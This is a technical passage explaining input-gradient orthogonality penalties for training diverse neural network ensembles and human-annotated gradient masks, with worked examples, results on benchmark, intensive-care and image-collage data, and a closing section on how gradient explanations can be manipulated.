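In step 4, one backward pass from the sum of a member's outputs gives the gradient for every example, as long as no layer mixes examples (batch normalisation does during training). Step 5 compares the gradients at each example before averaging over the batch, because averaging the gradients first would let opposite gradients at different examples cancel.

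Step 6 accounts for most of the extra time and memory, because the penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the input and training must differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Ross and colleagues report that this uses more memory and makes training take about 1.5 times as long as without the penalty. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that $M$ members require on the order of $M^2$ network evaluations, but a program that stores and reuses each gradient needs only $M$. Only the number of dot products then grows with the number of pairs, and they take little computation.

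The penalty takes less computation when the members are small. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 small classifiers at once on a laptop's graphics card. For photographs, they put the classifiers on top of a pretrained feature extractor whose weights stayed fixed, and took gradients with respect to the extractor's outputs. Teney and colleagues point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that the input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the penalty requires no second derivatives.

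### Setting the strength

Published values of $\lambda$ are not interchangeable because the papers add up the terms differently. The 2018 formula counts each pair once, while the later one, as written, counts each pair twice. *Predicting is not Understanding* divides the prediction losses by $M$ and the penalty by $M^2$. With eight members, $\lambda = 1$ in the 2018 formula therefore corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$ in the later formula and $\lambda = 4$ in *Predicting is not Understanding*.

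In 2018, Ross and colleagues recommended choosing $\lambda$ so that the penalty starts at about the same size as the sum of the prediction losses, and they used 0.1 throughout. The same $\lambda$ gives the penalty far more weight, relative to the losses, in a large ensemble than in a small one. On a two-class problem, an untrained member's cross-entropy is about 0.69, so the losses of 13 members add up to about 9, while the penalty over their 78 pairs can reach $78\lambda$. A two-member ensemble has a total loss of about 1.4 and a penalty of at most $\lambda$.

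For their later experiments, Ross and colleagues tried 16 penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 10 and kept the one that performed best on validation data. This method can favour too weak a penalty when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In experiments on photographs of activities with misleading backgrounds, Teney and colleagues found no reliable way to set the strength without using the out-of-distribution test set, so they tuned it on that set.

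If the penalty is too strong, the members differ but classify badly. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) reports this from early experiments with such penalties and recommends adding a different fixed random function to each member instead. This makes the members differ without adding a loss term that competes with the prediction loss, but it does not steer them towards different features.

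### Squared cosine or signed dot product

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues penalise the plain dot product,

$$\delta_{ij}(x) = \nabla f_i(x)\cdot\nabla f_j(x),$$

summed over pairs and examples. They do not square it or divide by the lengths, although *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* describes the penalty as a cosine distance. The two penalties disagree about which gradients count as diverse:

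| Gradients | Dot product | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ | 24 | 0.92 |
| The same, at half the length | 6 | 0.92 |
| $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$, orthogonal | 0 | 0 |
| $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$, opposed | $-25$ | 1 |

Halving both members' gradients cuts their dot product by three quarters, although the members still respond to the same changes in the input. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can shrink gradients in this way. They compared it with penalties that only shrink gradients and concluded that shrinking helps but does not account for the whole benefit.

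Gradients that point in opposite directions minimise the dot product, for given lengths, but maximise the squared cosine. This matters even for the linear bird models, which fit the training photographs whenever their two weights add up to 1. The models $(1+t,-t)$ and $(-t,1+t)$ both fit for any $t$. Their dot product is $-2t(1+t)$, which falls without limit as $t$ grows, so the dot-product penalty has no minimum here. At $t=1$ the weights are $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and each model counts one of the features as evidence against a bird. Among these pairs with $t\geq0$, the squared cosine is lowest at $t=0$, which gives the pure sky and shape detectors. Other orthogonal pairs also fit, such as $(2,-1)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, so the squared cosine does not single out the pure detectors among all pairs. In real data two features rarely coincide so exactly, so large opposing weights would spoil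 the fit on some training examples.

With many members, a further difference appears. If $v_i$ is the gradient of member $i$, then

$$\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\cdot v_j = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i\|v_i\|^2.$$

For gradients of fixed length, the total is lowest when they add up to zero. Sixteen members with gradient $v$ and sixteen with $-v$ reach this minimum, even though all 32 respond to the same direction. Training for accuracy discourages this arrangement, but the penalty does not.

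Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, want opposed gradients. They train ensembles to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, and an alteration that raises one member's loss should ideally lower another's. They keep the sign of the cosine and combine the pairs as

$$\log\sum_{i<j}\exp(\cos_{ij}),$$

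a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine. A fully aligned pair gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a fully opposed one, so an opposed pair cannot make up for an aligned pair as easily as in a plain sum.

Teney and colleagues tried many alternatives to the sum of dot products, including cosine distances, a log-sum-exp over the dot products and the determinant of the matrix of all dot products, but none did better. The determinant is the squared volume that the gradients span, so it is zero whenever one gradient is a linear combination of the others. Ross and colleagues had suggested a penalty of this kind for future work. Teney and colleagues also tried four ways of normalising the gradients, none of which worked, and squaring them, which failed completely. Taking absolute values, or only the positive or negative parts, made little difference.

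These failures contrast with the good results Ross and colleagues got with normalised gradients on tabular data. *Predicting is not Understanding* uses the squared cosine on pixels but returns to the dot product on the features of a pretrained network. The paper's authors say they do not know why the dot product worked better there. Neither formula is a safe default for all inputs, so it makes sense to try both.

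*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) takes a Bayesian approach. It treats the ensemble members as samples of plausible models and pushes their input gradients apart, which does not necessarily worsen the fit at the training points.

### Which output to differentiate

Ross and colleagues differentiate the log-odds and not the probability. If $p$ is the probability that corresponds to log-odds $f$, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla f$. Both gradients point the same way, so the exact cosine is the same. But programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and in the 2018 paper it is $10^{-6}$:

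$$\cos^2(v,w) \approx \frac{(v\cdot w)^2}{(v\cdot v)(w\cdot w)+10^{-6}}.$$

If two members have identical log-odds gradients of length 1 and both give a probability of 0.999, their probability gradients have a length of about 0.001. The product in the denominator is then about $10^{-12}$, and the penalty is about $10^{-6}$ when it should be 1. The penalty would therefore nearly vanish on the examples that both members classify with confidence. The constant can also weaken the penalty when log-odds are used, halving it for two aligned gradients once their lengths fall to about 0.03. Checking typical gradient lengths before choosing the constant avoids this.

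With several classes, the penalty can use the gradient of any of several outputs. Teney and colleagues use the highest predicted score, and its logit worked about equally well. The score of the correct class and the classification loss both did worse. One likely reason the loss did worse is that its gradient shrinks as a member fits the example, so the dot product of two such gradients also shrinks during training. Mucsányi and colleagues instead join the gradients of all the logits into one vector. This can let a member lower the penalty without changing its predictions, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. Subtracting the mean logit from each logit before taking the gradients prevents this.

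On features from a pretrained network, Teney and colleagues got clearly better results by multiplying each component of the gradient by the feature's value before taking the dot product. For a linear classifier, each of these multiplied components is the amount that feature adds to the score. A feature that is zero for a given image doesn't affect the dot product.

### Activation functions and input units

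The activation function affects the penalty because its derivative appears in the input gradient. A network with one hidden layer, hidden weights $w_k$, biases $b_k$, output weights $a_k$ and activation function $\phi$ has the gradient

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_k a_k\,\phi'(w_k\cdot x+b_k)\,w_k.$$

With ReLU, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, $\phi'$ is either 1 or 0, so the penalty can change the weights of active units but gives no signal about when a unit should switch on. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that ReLU left many zeros in the gradients, which blocked training on the penalty, so they switched to leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values. Ross and colleagues used ReLU for their main measurements but got more consistent behaviour on synthetic data from softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh gave inconsistent results, which Ross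 and colleagues suspect is because both functions flatten out for large inputs.

The angle between two gradients also depends on the units of the inputs. For example, the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal. Recording the first input in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its values ten times larger and the derivatives with respect to it ten times smaller. The gradients become $(0.1,1)$ and $(0.1,-1)$, with a cosine of $-0.98$, so the squared cosine rises from 0 to 0.96 even though the models have not changed. Ross and colleagues therefore rescale every input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training.

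### How many members fit

If the input has $D$ components, at most $D$ members can have non-zero gradients that are exactly orthogonal to one another at a given point. Suppose a linear combination $\sum_i c_i v_i$ of these gradients is zero. Taking its dot product with $v_j$ gives $c_j\|v_j\|^2 = 0$, and since $v_j$ is non-zero, $c_j = 0$. This holds for every $j$, so the gradients are linearly independent, and a $D$-dimensional space contains at most $D$ linearly independent vectors.

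Going past $D$ costs surprisingly little. The average squared cosine between $M > D$ gradients cannot be lower than

$$\frac{M-D}{D(M-1)}.$$

For three gradients in a plane, the lowest possible mean squared cosine between pairs is 0.25, reached when the lines they lie along are 60 degrees apart. For 32 gradients in 24 dimensions, the minimum is 0.011, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude.

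In high dimensions, a very large number of directions can be nearly orthogonal to one another. If every component of a $D$-dimensional vector is set to $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin flip, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard probability bound, shows that at least $e^{Dc^2/4}$ such vectors can coexist with all pairwise cosines between $-c$ and $c$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $D = 150{,}528$, which allows more than $10^{163}$ directions with cosines within 0.1 of zero. *Predicting is not Understanding* states that the number of models that satisfy the constraint grows exponentially with the input dimension. This is right for nearly orthogonal gradients, but the number of exactly orthogonal ones grows only in proportion to $D$.

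The members must also predict the labels, which usually sets a much lower limit on their number. Let $d$ be the difference between an average bird photograph and an average photograph of something else. For linear members with orthogonal gradients of length 1, the squared separations between the two classes add up to at most $\|d\|^2$, by Pythagoras's theorem. In the two-feature example, $d = (2,2)$ and $\|d\|^2 = 8$. A single model with its gradient along the diagonal has a squared separation of 8, while the sky and shape detectors have 4 each. With more members, the average squared separation is smaller, so noise in the inputs causes more errors.

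The 2018 paper defines a maximal set as a collection of accurate, locally independent models to which no other such model can be added. The size of this set is usually not known in advance. Ross and colleagues found that training with too many members produced models with low training accuracy rather than models with similar gradients. Teney and colleagues saw the prediction loss stay high for some members while the others converged normally. A practical approach is therefore to add members until some fail to fit the training data, tracking each member's loss separately because an average would hide the failures.

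## Results of the gradient penalty on tabular, clinical and collage data

### Boundaries through empty space

Ross and colleagues first tried the squared-cosine penalty on the two-dimensional datasets with gaps, where negative correlation learning had only moved the boundaries sideways. Pairs of models trained with this penalty still labelled the training points correctly, but their boundaries crossed the gaps in different directions.

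Suppose one class clusters around $(1,1)$ and the other around $(-1,-1)$. Ordinary training tends towards the diagonal boundary halfway between them, which is as far as possible from both, so two networks with different seeds agree almost everywhere. Their gradients both lie along $(1,1)$, and the squared cosine is 1. A vertical and a horizontal boundary also separate the clusters, and their gradients have a squared cosine of 0. These two classifiers disagree around $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, where there are no training points. Their margins are smaller, because each boundary passes at a distance of 1 from the cluster centres instead of 1.41.

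A third cluster at $(1,-1)$ that belonged to the first class would rule out the horizontal boundary. The number of accurate, locally independent members possible therefore depends on how ambiguous the dataset is.

### Five benchmarks, split two ways

For real data, Ross and colleagues used five public classification datasets: mushroom, ionosphere, sonar, SPECTF (heart scans) and electricity. They compared the penalty with five other methods: random restarts (members trained separately from different seeds), bagging (each member trains on its own random resample of the data), the boosting method AdaBoost, negative correlation learning, and amended cross-entropy, which adapts negative correlation learning to classifiers. They scored the combined prediction of the whole ensemble for every method, so they didn't need to select a good member.

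The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Each dataset was split in two ways, at random and for extrapolation. In the extrapolation split, the members trained on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and were tested on examples from the outer half. The methods performed fairly similarly on random splits. On the extrapolation split of ionosphere, a set of radar signals, the penalty reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for random restarts. This means that 4% of the pairs of one positive and one negative example were ranked in the wrong order with the penalty, compared with 13% with random restarts. On sonar, where the task is to distinguish metal cylinders from rocks by their echoes, the penalty brought no gain.

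The validation data in the extrapolation split also came from the outer half, so tuning the penalty strength on them used some information about the shifted data. The competing methods had the same validation data, but random restarts have no penalty strength to tune, while the gradient penalty was tuned over 16 strengths. The ionosphere result therefore applies when a labelled sample from the new conditions is already available. It is weaker evidence about how the method performs when the strength must be chosen without such a sample.

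Ensembles with a lower squared cosine also tended to make less correlated errors on held-out data. This is useful because computing the squared cosine requires no labels.

### Intensive care with many records and with few

The largest test was a clinical one: predicting which intensive-care patients would die, from inputs such as age, weight, urine output and blood values. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. With 1,000 training cases, the results were:

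| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random restarts | 0.684 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.697 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.711 |

Out of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the penalised ensemble ranked about 27 more correctly than random restarts did. The improvement is real but modest, and penalising predictions instead achieved about half of it.

With the full training data, the gain disappeared. Validation then selected the weakest penalty strength tested, 0.0001. At that strength, even with 13 members whose gradients were perfectly aligned, the penalty would add only about 0.016 to the loss, so it was effectively turned off.

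Ross and colleagues report 1,053,490 patient visits in the full dataset, but these cannot be separate hospital stays, because *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* reports only 53,423 adult admissions and 38,597 adult patients. Ross and colleagues selected patients in the same way as *Predicting intervention onset in the ICU with switching state space models* (Ghassemi, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which had a cohort of 36,050 patients. If the two cohorts were about the same size, each patient contributed about 29 rows on average.

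A thousand rows drawn at random from such a table come from nearly a thousand different people, so the full data had about 36 times as many patients, rather than a thousand times as many. The benefit of the penalty therefore disappeared somewhere between 1,000 and 36,000 patients, a range that includes many clinical datasets. Anyone repeating the study should also keep all of a patient's rows on the same side of the split, since a network could otherwise score well by recognising patients it had already seen.

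A related penalty has done well on small tabular datasets with no distribution shift. *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the hidden units of a single network as the ensemble members. For each example, it penalises the absolute cosine similarity between the input gradients of two units, and a second term pushes each unit to respond to few input features. To save computation, it samples 50 pairs of units per example.

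On 20 public datasets with ordinary test splits, the gradient penalty from Jeffares and colleagues had the lowest test error on ten and the second lowest on six. Its average rank among eight methods was 1.9 for regression and 1.7 for classification, compared with 3.4 and 2.7 for weight decay, the next best. On a temperature-forecasting dataset, weight decay and dropout also reduced overfitting, but they made the units' gradients more alike. When Jeffares and colleagues applied the ambiguity decomposition to the units, they found that only their penalty lowered the error by raising diversity.

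These results show that input-gradient diversity can act as a useful regulariser when data are limited. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from orthogonality, because the main comparison always used both terms together. The gain is also small on larger problems. Adding the penalty to a transformer for tabular data raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which brought the tuned network level with the best boosted decision trees.

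### Few members or many

Penalty strength and ensemble size have to be chosen together. Ross and colleagues give the example of a strength of 1 for two members and $10^{-2.33}$ (about 0.005) for 13 members.

The larger number of pairs explains only a small part of the difference in penalty strength. Each member of the larger ensemble is paired with 12 others instead of one, but the strength is about 214 times lower, so the total penalty on each member is weighted about 18 times less. A likely reason for the rest is that 13 accurate members have to share the features that predict the label, so a strong penalty would push some of them into directions that predict very little.

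A grid search should therefore cover ensemble size and penalty strength jointly. Tuning $\lambda$ on a pair and then adding members will probably make the penalty too strong. The small ensemble with the strong penalty suits a user who wants to interpret the individual members as well as average them, because two models are easier to compare than 13.

### What the clinicians saw

Ross and colleagues compared two models this way with the help of two clinicians. They plotted the mortality models' input gradients across patients, which show whether a small increase in each measurement would raise or lower the predicted risk.

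In the ordinary networks, the predicted risk rose with age and blood urea and fell with weight and urine output, which made sense to the clinicians. But it also fell slightly as creatinine rose, which puzzled them because the kidneys clear both urea and creatinine from the blood, so a high level of either is a sign of kidney failure. In the pair trained with the penalty, one member had the expected positive association with creatinine. The clinicians learned from this that the data supported the association they knew, and that the ordinary networks did not show it because they relied on urea.

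A linear example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Scale urea, creatinine and death to the same variance, and let urea correlate with death at $r_u = 0.30$, creatinine at $r_c = 0.15$, and the two with each other at $\rho = 0.70$. Least squares gives creatinine the weight

$$w_c = \frac{r_c - \rho\,r_u}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{0.15-0.21}{0.51} \approx -0.12,$$

and urea the weight $(0.30-0.105)/0.51 \approx 0.38$. Creatinine gets a negative weight even though patients with more of it die more often, because urea already accounts for more than the whole association.

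If the second member's gradient is orthogonal to $(0.38, -0.12)$, it must lie along $(0.12, 0.38)$ or its opposite, and the opposite would rank patients worse than chance. The second member therefore gives creatinine a large positive weight. In this example, the penalty forces the sign of creatinine's weight to change regardless of the medical facts. The positive gradient fairly describes what creatinine predicts when a model makes little use of urea, but it does not show that the ordinary network was wrong.

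There is a medical reason why the ordinary network might have been right. Markl-Le Levé, Hillinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Urea–Creatinine Ratio as Marker of Catabolism*, explain that muscle breakdown probably raises urea, while losing muscle lowers creatinine production. They cite earlier work that links a high urea–creatinine ratio with death in long intensive-care stays. If two patients have the same urea, the one with less creatinine has the higher ratio and may be wasting away. The negative gradient could therefore be a real signal, although Markl-Le Levé and colleagues also list other causes of a high ratio, such as bleeding in the gut and a protein-rich diet.

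I would not take either sign as a finding about kidneys on this evidence.

 The two members are more useful as a prompt for a clinician's questions than as an answer to them.

### Four-block collages from raw pixels

Nobody knows how many separate features predict death in the intensive-care data. Teney and colleagues built their collages with four separate predictive features, so the collages are a clearer test of whether the penalty finds features that ordinary training ignores.

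The training set had 51,200 grey-scale collages, and each of the four test sets had 10,240. Each collage showed a zero or a one from MNIST, a zero or a one from SVHN, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. Teney and colleagues shrank the images by a factor of four and fed the pixels directly into networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. They trained all members together for 65 passes through the data, using the plain dot product as the penalty.

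The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best member on each test set. Chance is 50%, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs. Each comparison method had 32 members.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (only this block predictive) | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |
| Different seeds only | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
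| Dropout | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Penalty on gradient size (L1) | 98.9 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| Penalty on squared gradient length | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| Penalty on squared logits | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 members | 97.3 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 6.0 | 59.6 ± 4.0 | 55.8 ± 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 members | 96.6 ± 1.2 | 72.1 ± 10.3 | 64.6 ± 4.0 | 58.4 ± 1.4 | 72.9 |
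| Gradient penalty, 32 members | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 5.3 | 69.2 ± 2.8 | 61.1 ± 1.0 | 76.9 |
| Gradient penalty, 64 members | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 5.8 | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 60.8 ± 0.9 | 77.0 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 members | 95.8 ± 0.8 | 84.7 ± 4.0 | 71.7 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.2 | 78.5 |

Penalties that only shrink gradients left every member on the digit, so on the collages the whole gain must come from comparing the members.

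With eight members, the best member's accuracy was 81% of the way from chance to the upper bound on SVHN (house numbers), but only 35% on Fashion-MNIST and 31% on CIFAR-10. With 96 members, these shares rose to 87%, 79% and 63%. The two harder blocks, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, thus gained most from the larger collection, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only 5.9 points. Teney and colleagues attribute the dip on SVHN at 16 members to noise, which is plausible given a standard deviation of 10.3.

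Even in large collections, more members rely on the digits and the clothes than on the other two blocks. One possible reason is that two members can respond to different strokes of the same digit and still have orthogonal gradients. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 follow-up by the same authors, extended the method so that it needs fewer members.

The members specialised, though not perfectly. In the collections of 32, the member that did best on MNIST scored 95.4% there and about 50% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The best member on CIFAR-10 also scored 56.1% on Fashion-MNIST, well above chance.

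Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best member for each column, a practice called oracle selection. Luck cannot explain the results. On 10,240 images, the accuracy of a guessing model has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the best of 96 such models would reach only about 51%. The results show that for each block, the collection contains a member that uses it, but not that a user could find that member without the test labels.

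Averaging would not remove the need to choose a member. If four perfect specialists, one per block, had equal votes and only one block were predictive, the other three would vote at random. The correct label would win outright half the time and tie in another three-eighths of cases, so with ties broken at random the ensemble would be right 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the correct specialist alone.

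### Where the penalty earns its cost

Averaging can still improve a ranking without making it perfect. In the sky and shape example, suppose that the sky in the test photographs is blue at random but the shape still gives the label. An ensemble of sky detectors has an AUC of 0.5. The average of one sky detector and one shape detector has an AUC of 0.875, because it fails to rank a bird above a non-bird only when both get an output of 0. The same may have happened on the outer half of ionosphere, where some inputs that predicted the label near the centre could have stopped predicting it.

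The average of those two linear detectors is the mixed model, $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, which a single network could have learned. A network often does learn it when the features are imperfect and there is plenty of data from the right distribution, since combining two noisy measurements predicts better than either one. The penalty then adds little, which fits the result on the full intensive-care data. With 1,000 cases, networks seem more likely to rely on the few strongest inputs, and Ross and colleagues say the penalty helps mainly when training data is limited or the test distribution has shifted.

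An ordinary validation set will show when data are scarce, because the penalised ensemble then scores better on it. On the collages, though, an ensemble trained without the penalty would score best on such a set.

Each feature must also be enough to predict the label on its own. If the label is the product $x_1x_2$, with each input equally often $+1$ and $-1$, neither input alone predicts the label, and every accurate member has to use both. A strong penalty can then increase diversity only by making some members less accurate or through differences in how their functions curve between the training points, and neither gives the user a second feature.

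## Penalising the wrong reasons with human annotations

A user who already knows that the sky is a shortcut can mark it in each training photograph and penalise a single network for responding to it, without needing a pair of different models. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks this way in *Right for the Right Reasons*, and the ensemble penalty grew out of their method.

### The masked-gradient loss

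The annotation for example $n$ is a mask $A_n$ with one entry per input component, 1 where an expert considers the component irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

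The first term is the cross-entropy and the last is ordinary weight decay. The middle term grows when the output responds to a marked component. An example with no marks adds nothing to this term, so users don't have to annotate all the data. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

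For the linear bird models, marking the sky gives a penalty of $\lambda_1 w_1^2$ when the penalty acts directly on the output. The models that fit the training photographs have $w_1+w_2=1$, and of these only $(0,1)$, the shape detector, has no penalty.

Using the sum of log-probabilities keeps the penalty strong on examples that the network classifies with confidence, where a penalty on the probability's gradient would be weak. With two classes, log-odds $f$ and probability $p$, the gradient of the sum is $(1-2p)\nabla f$, and the factor $1-2p$ is $-0.998$ at $p=0.999$. The factor is zero at $p=0.5$, so the penalty has little effect on an untrained network.

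Ross and colleagues recommend choosing the strength $\lambda_1$ so that the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal, as with the later ensemble penalty. In most of their experiments, this meant setting $\lambda_1$ to 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much stronger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

### Results with masks

In the toy colour task, each image is a grid of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ from each other. In the other class, neither is true. Networks learned the corner rule from every random start. When annotations marked the corners as irrelevant, they learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every mini-batch included annotated examples. With intermediate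 amounts of annotation or penalty, the networks used both rules.

Masks can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners had the opposite effect on small training sets, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

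One tabular dataset combined four flower measurements with 30 breast tumour measurements, so that both parts predicted the same label. The network's average test accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test set. After training with those four columns marked as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Decoy MNIST adds a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each digit image. The shade of the patch encodes the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data but only 55% on the test data, while the same architecture scored 96% on unmodified digits. Annotating the patches as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to the 96% level.

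The text experiment had no human masks. Ross and colleagues used gradients to see which words a 94% accurate classifier relied on to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One was "edu", which the classifier treated as evidence for atheism. An annotator might well want to mark that word, but would first have to find it among 5,000 inputs.

### Finding another explanation without annotations

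When nobody knows which components are wrong, the first network's own gradients can supply the mask. The procedure, which Ross and colleagues call find-another-explanation, has four steps:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. At each training example, mark every component whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one.
3. Add these marks to any from earlier rounds and train the next network with the combined mask.
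4. Repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

They usually set $c$ to 0.67, which marked between 2% and 5% of the components. On the toy colours, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, trained with a penalty a thousand times stronger, had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected because the dataset has only two rules.

On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the accuracy of an ordinary network on unmodified digits, but in the last round some gradients returned to the patches. By then the mask also covered many strokes of the digits. Because the penalty discourages the use of marked components without ruling it out, relying on the patch may again have given a lower loss. On the flower and tumour data, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, so selecting by training accuracy would have picked a worse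 network. On the newsgroup posts, the important words changed from round to round and test accuracy was unstable.

The procedure can also stop too early. Suppose the first network is the mixed bird model, $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. Its two gradient components are equal, so step 2 marks both, and the second network has no features left to use. The user gets only one model, although the data contain two rules. Ross and colleagues started from this problem in 2018, noting that when several distinct models fit, standard training tends to return a complex one that combines them.

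### Another model's gradient in place of the mask

Their solution was to train the models together and let each one's gradient take the place of the other's mask. Leaving out the division by gradient lengths that turns the second expression into the squared cosine, the two penalties at one example are

$$\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\sum_d\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2.$$

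Neither model is fixed, so two mixed bird detectors that differ slightly at the start can become a sky detector and a shape detector. If the first were fixed at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the second would need a gradient along $(1,-1)$, and its output would be the same for every training photograph.

The two penalties also square and add in different orders. The mask penalty squares each component first, so it is zero only if the model ignores every marked component. The ensemble penalty adds the products first, so positive and negative products can cancel even when both models use the same inputs. In Decoy MNIST, a mask over the patch rules out 16 of the 784 directions in which an image can change. Orthogonality to one patch detector rules out only one, so a second member can still use the patch through the other 15 patch directions.

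The 2018 paper derives the link between orthogonal gradients and local independence, but it has no theorem about maximal sets or sparse rules. Its experiments provide the evidence that the method recovers several distinct rules and that these are simpler than the model ordinary training finds. Sparsity does follow in the special case where every gradient component of every member is zero or positive, because the products cannot cancel and orthogonal members must therefore use entirely separate inputs. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ satisfy this condition, but the penalty does not keep the components nonnegative.

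| | Human mask | Orthogonal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before training | Marks on the irrelevant components of some examples | A number of members and a penalty strength |
| Needed after training | Little more, if the marks cover every shortcut | A way to choose among the members |
| Meaning of zero penalty at an example | Small changes to marked components do not affect the output | The small change that most raises one output leaves the other unchanged |
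| Typical failure | An unmarked shortcut remains | Both members use the shortcut in different ways |

Masks suit shortcuts that someone can name and locate. Ross and colleagues cite a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because those patients had received better care. A doctor who knows this can mark the asthma column for all patients at once. An orthogonality penalty might produce a member that ignores asthma, but someone would still have to recognise it as the right one. If nobody suspects the shortcut, an expert can inspect the diverse members first, then mark any shortcut they find and train a final model with a mask.

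Neither method easily handles features that share pixels. A mask over a bird's body covers both its colour and its outline, so annotators cannot use it to forbid one and allow the other.

Annotation also takes work. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) notes that software can draw the masks when the shortcut is systematic or easy to recognise. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) learns the masks during training, which gave better results than fixed masks in its tests. But a mask learned only from the labels could mark the sky as relevant, since the sky predicts them.

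### Small gradients in features the model still uses

All of this assumes that a small gradient means a model makes little use of a feature. A one-line function shows how that can fail. Let the sky value $x_1$ be $+1$ or $-1$, as before, and let

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\,(3x_1 - x_1^3).$$

This function gives $+1$ for blue skies and $-1$ for the rest, so it detects the sky perfectly. Its derivative, $\tfrac32(1-x_1^2)$, is zero at both values of $x_1$. Penalising the gradient with respect to the sky feature at the training photographs therefore has no effect on it.

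*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model's gradients can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing its decisions on real data. In its example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender and income with weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for tax, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender looks negligible.

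Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this result for data that lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For any classifier and any target gradient, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient close to the target. They also trained image networks to produce gradient maps showing the number 42, which lowered accuracy by about 0.2%.

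Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered the image without changing the network. A barely visible change to a photograph of a dog gave it the gradient map of a cat photograph, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. They attributed this to the strong curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to such a surface, so it can turn sharply over a short distance. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation when computing the gradient makes the manipulation harder.

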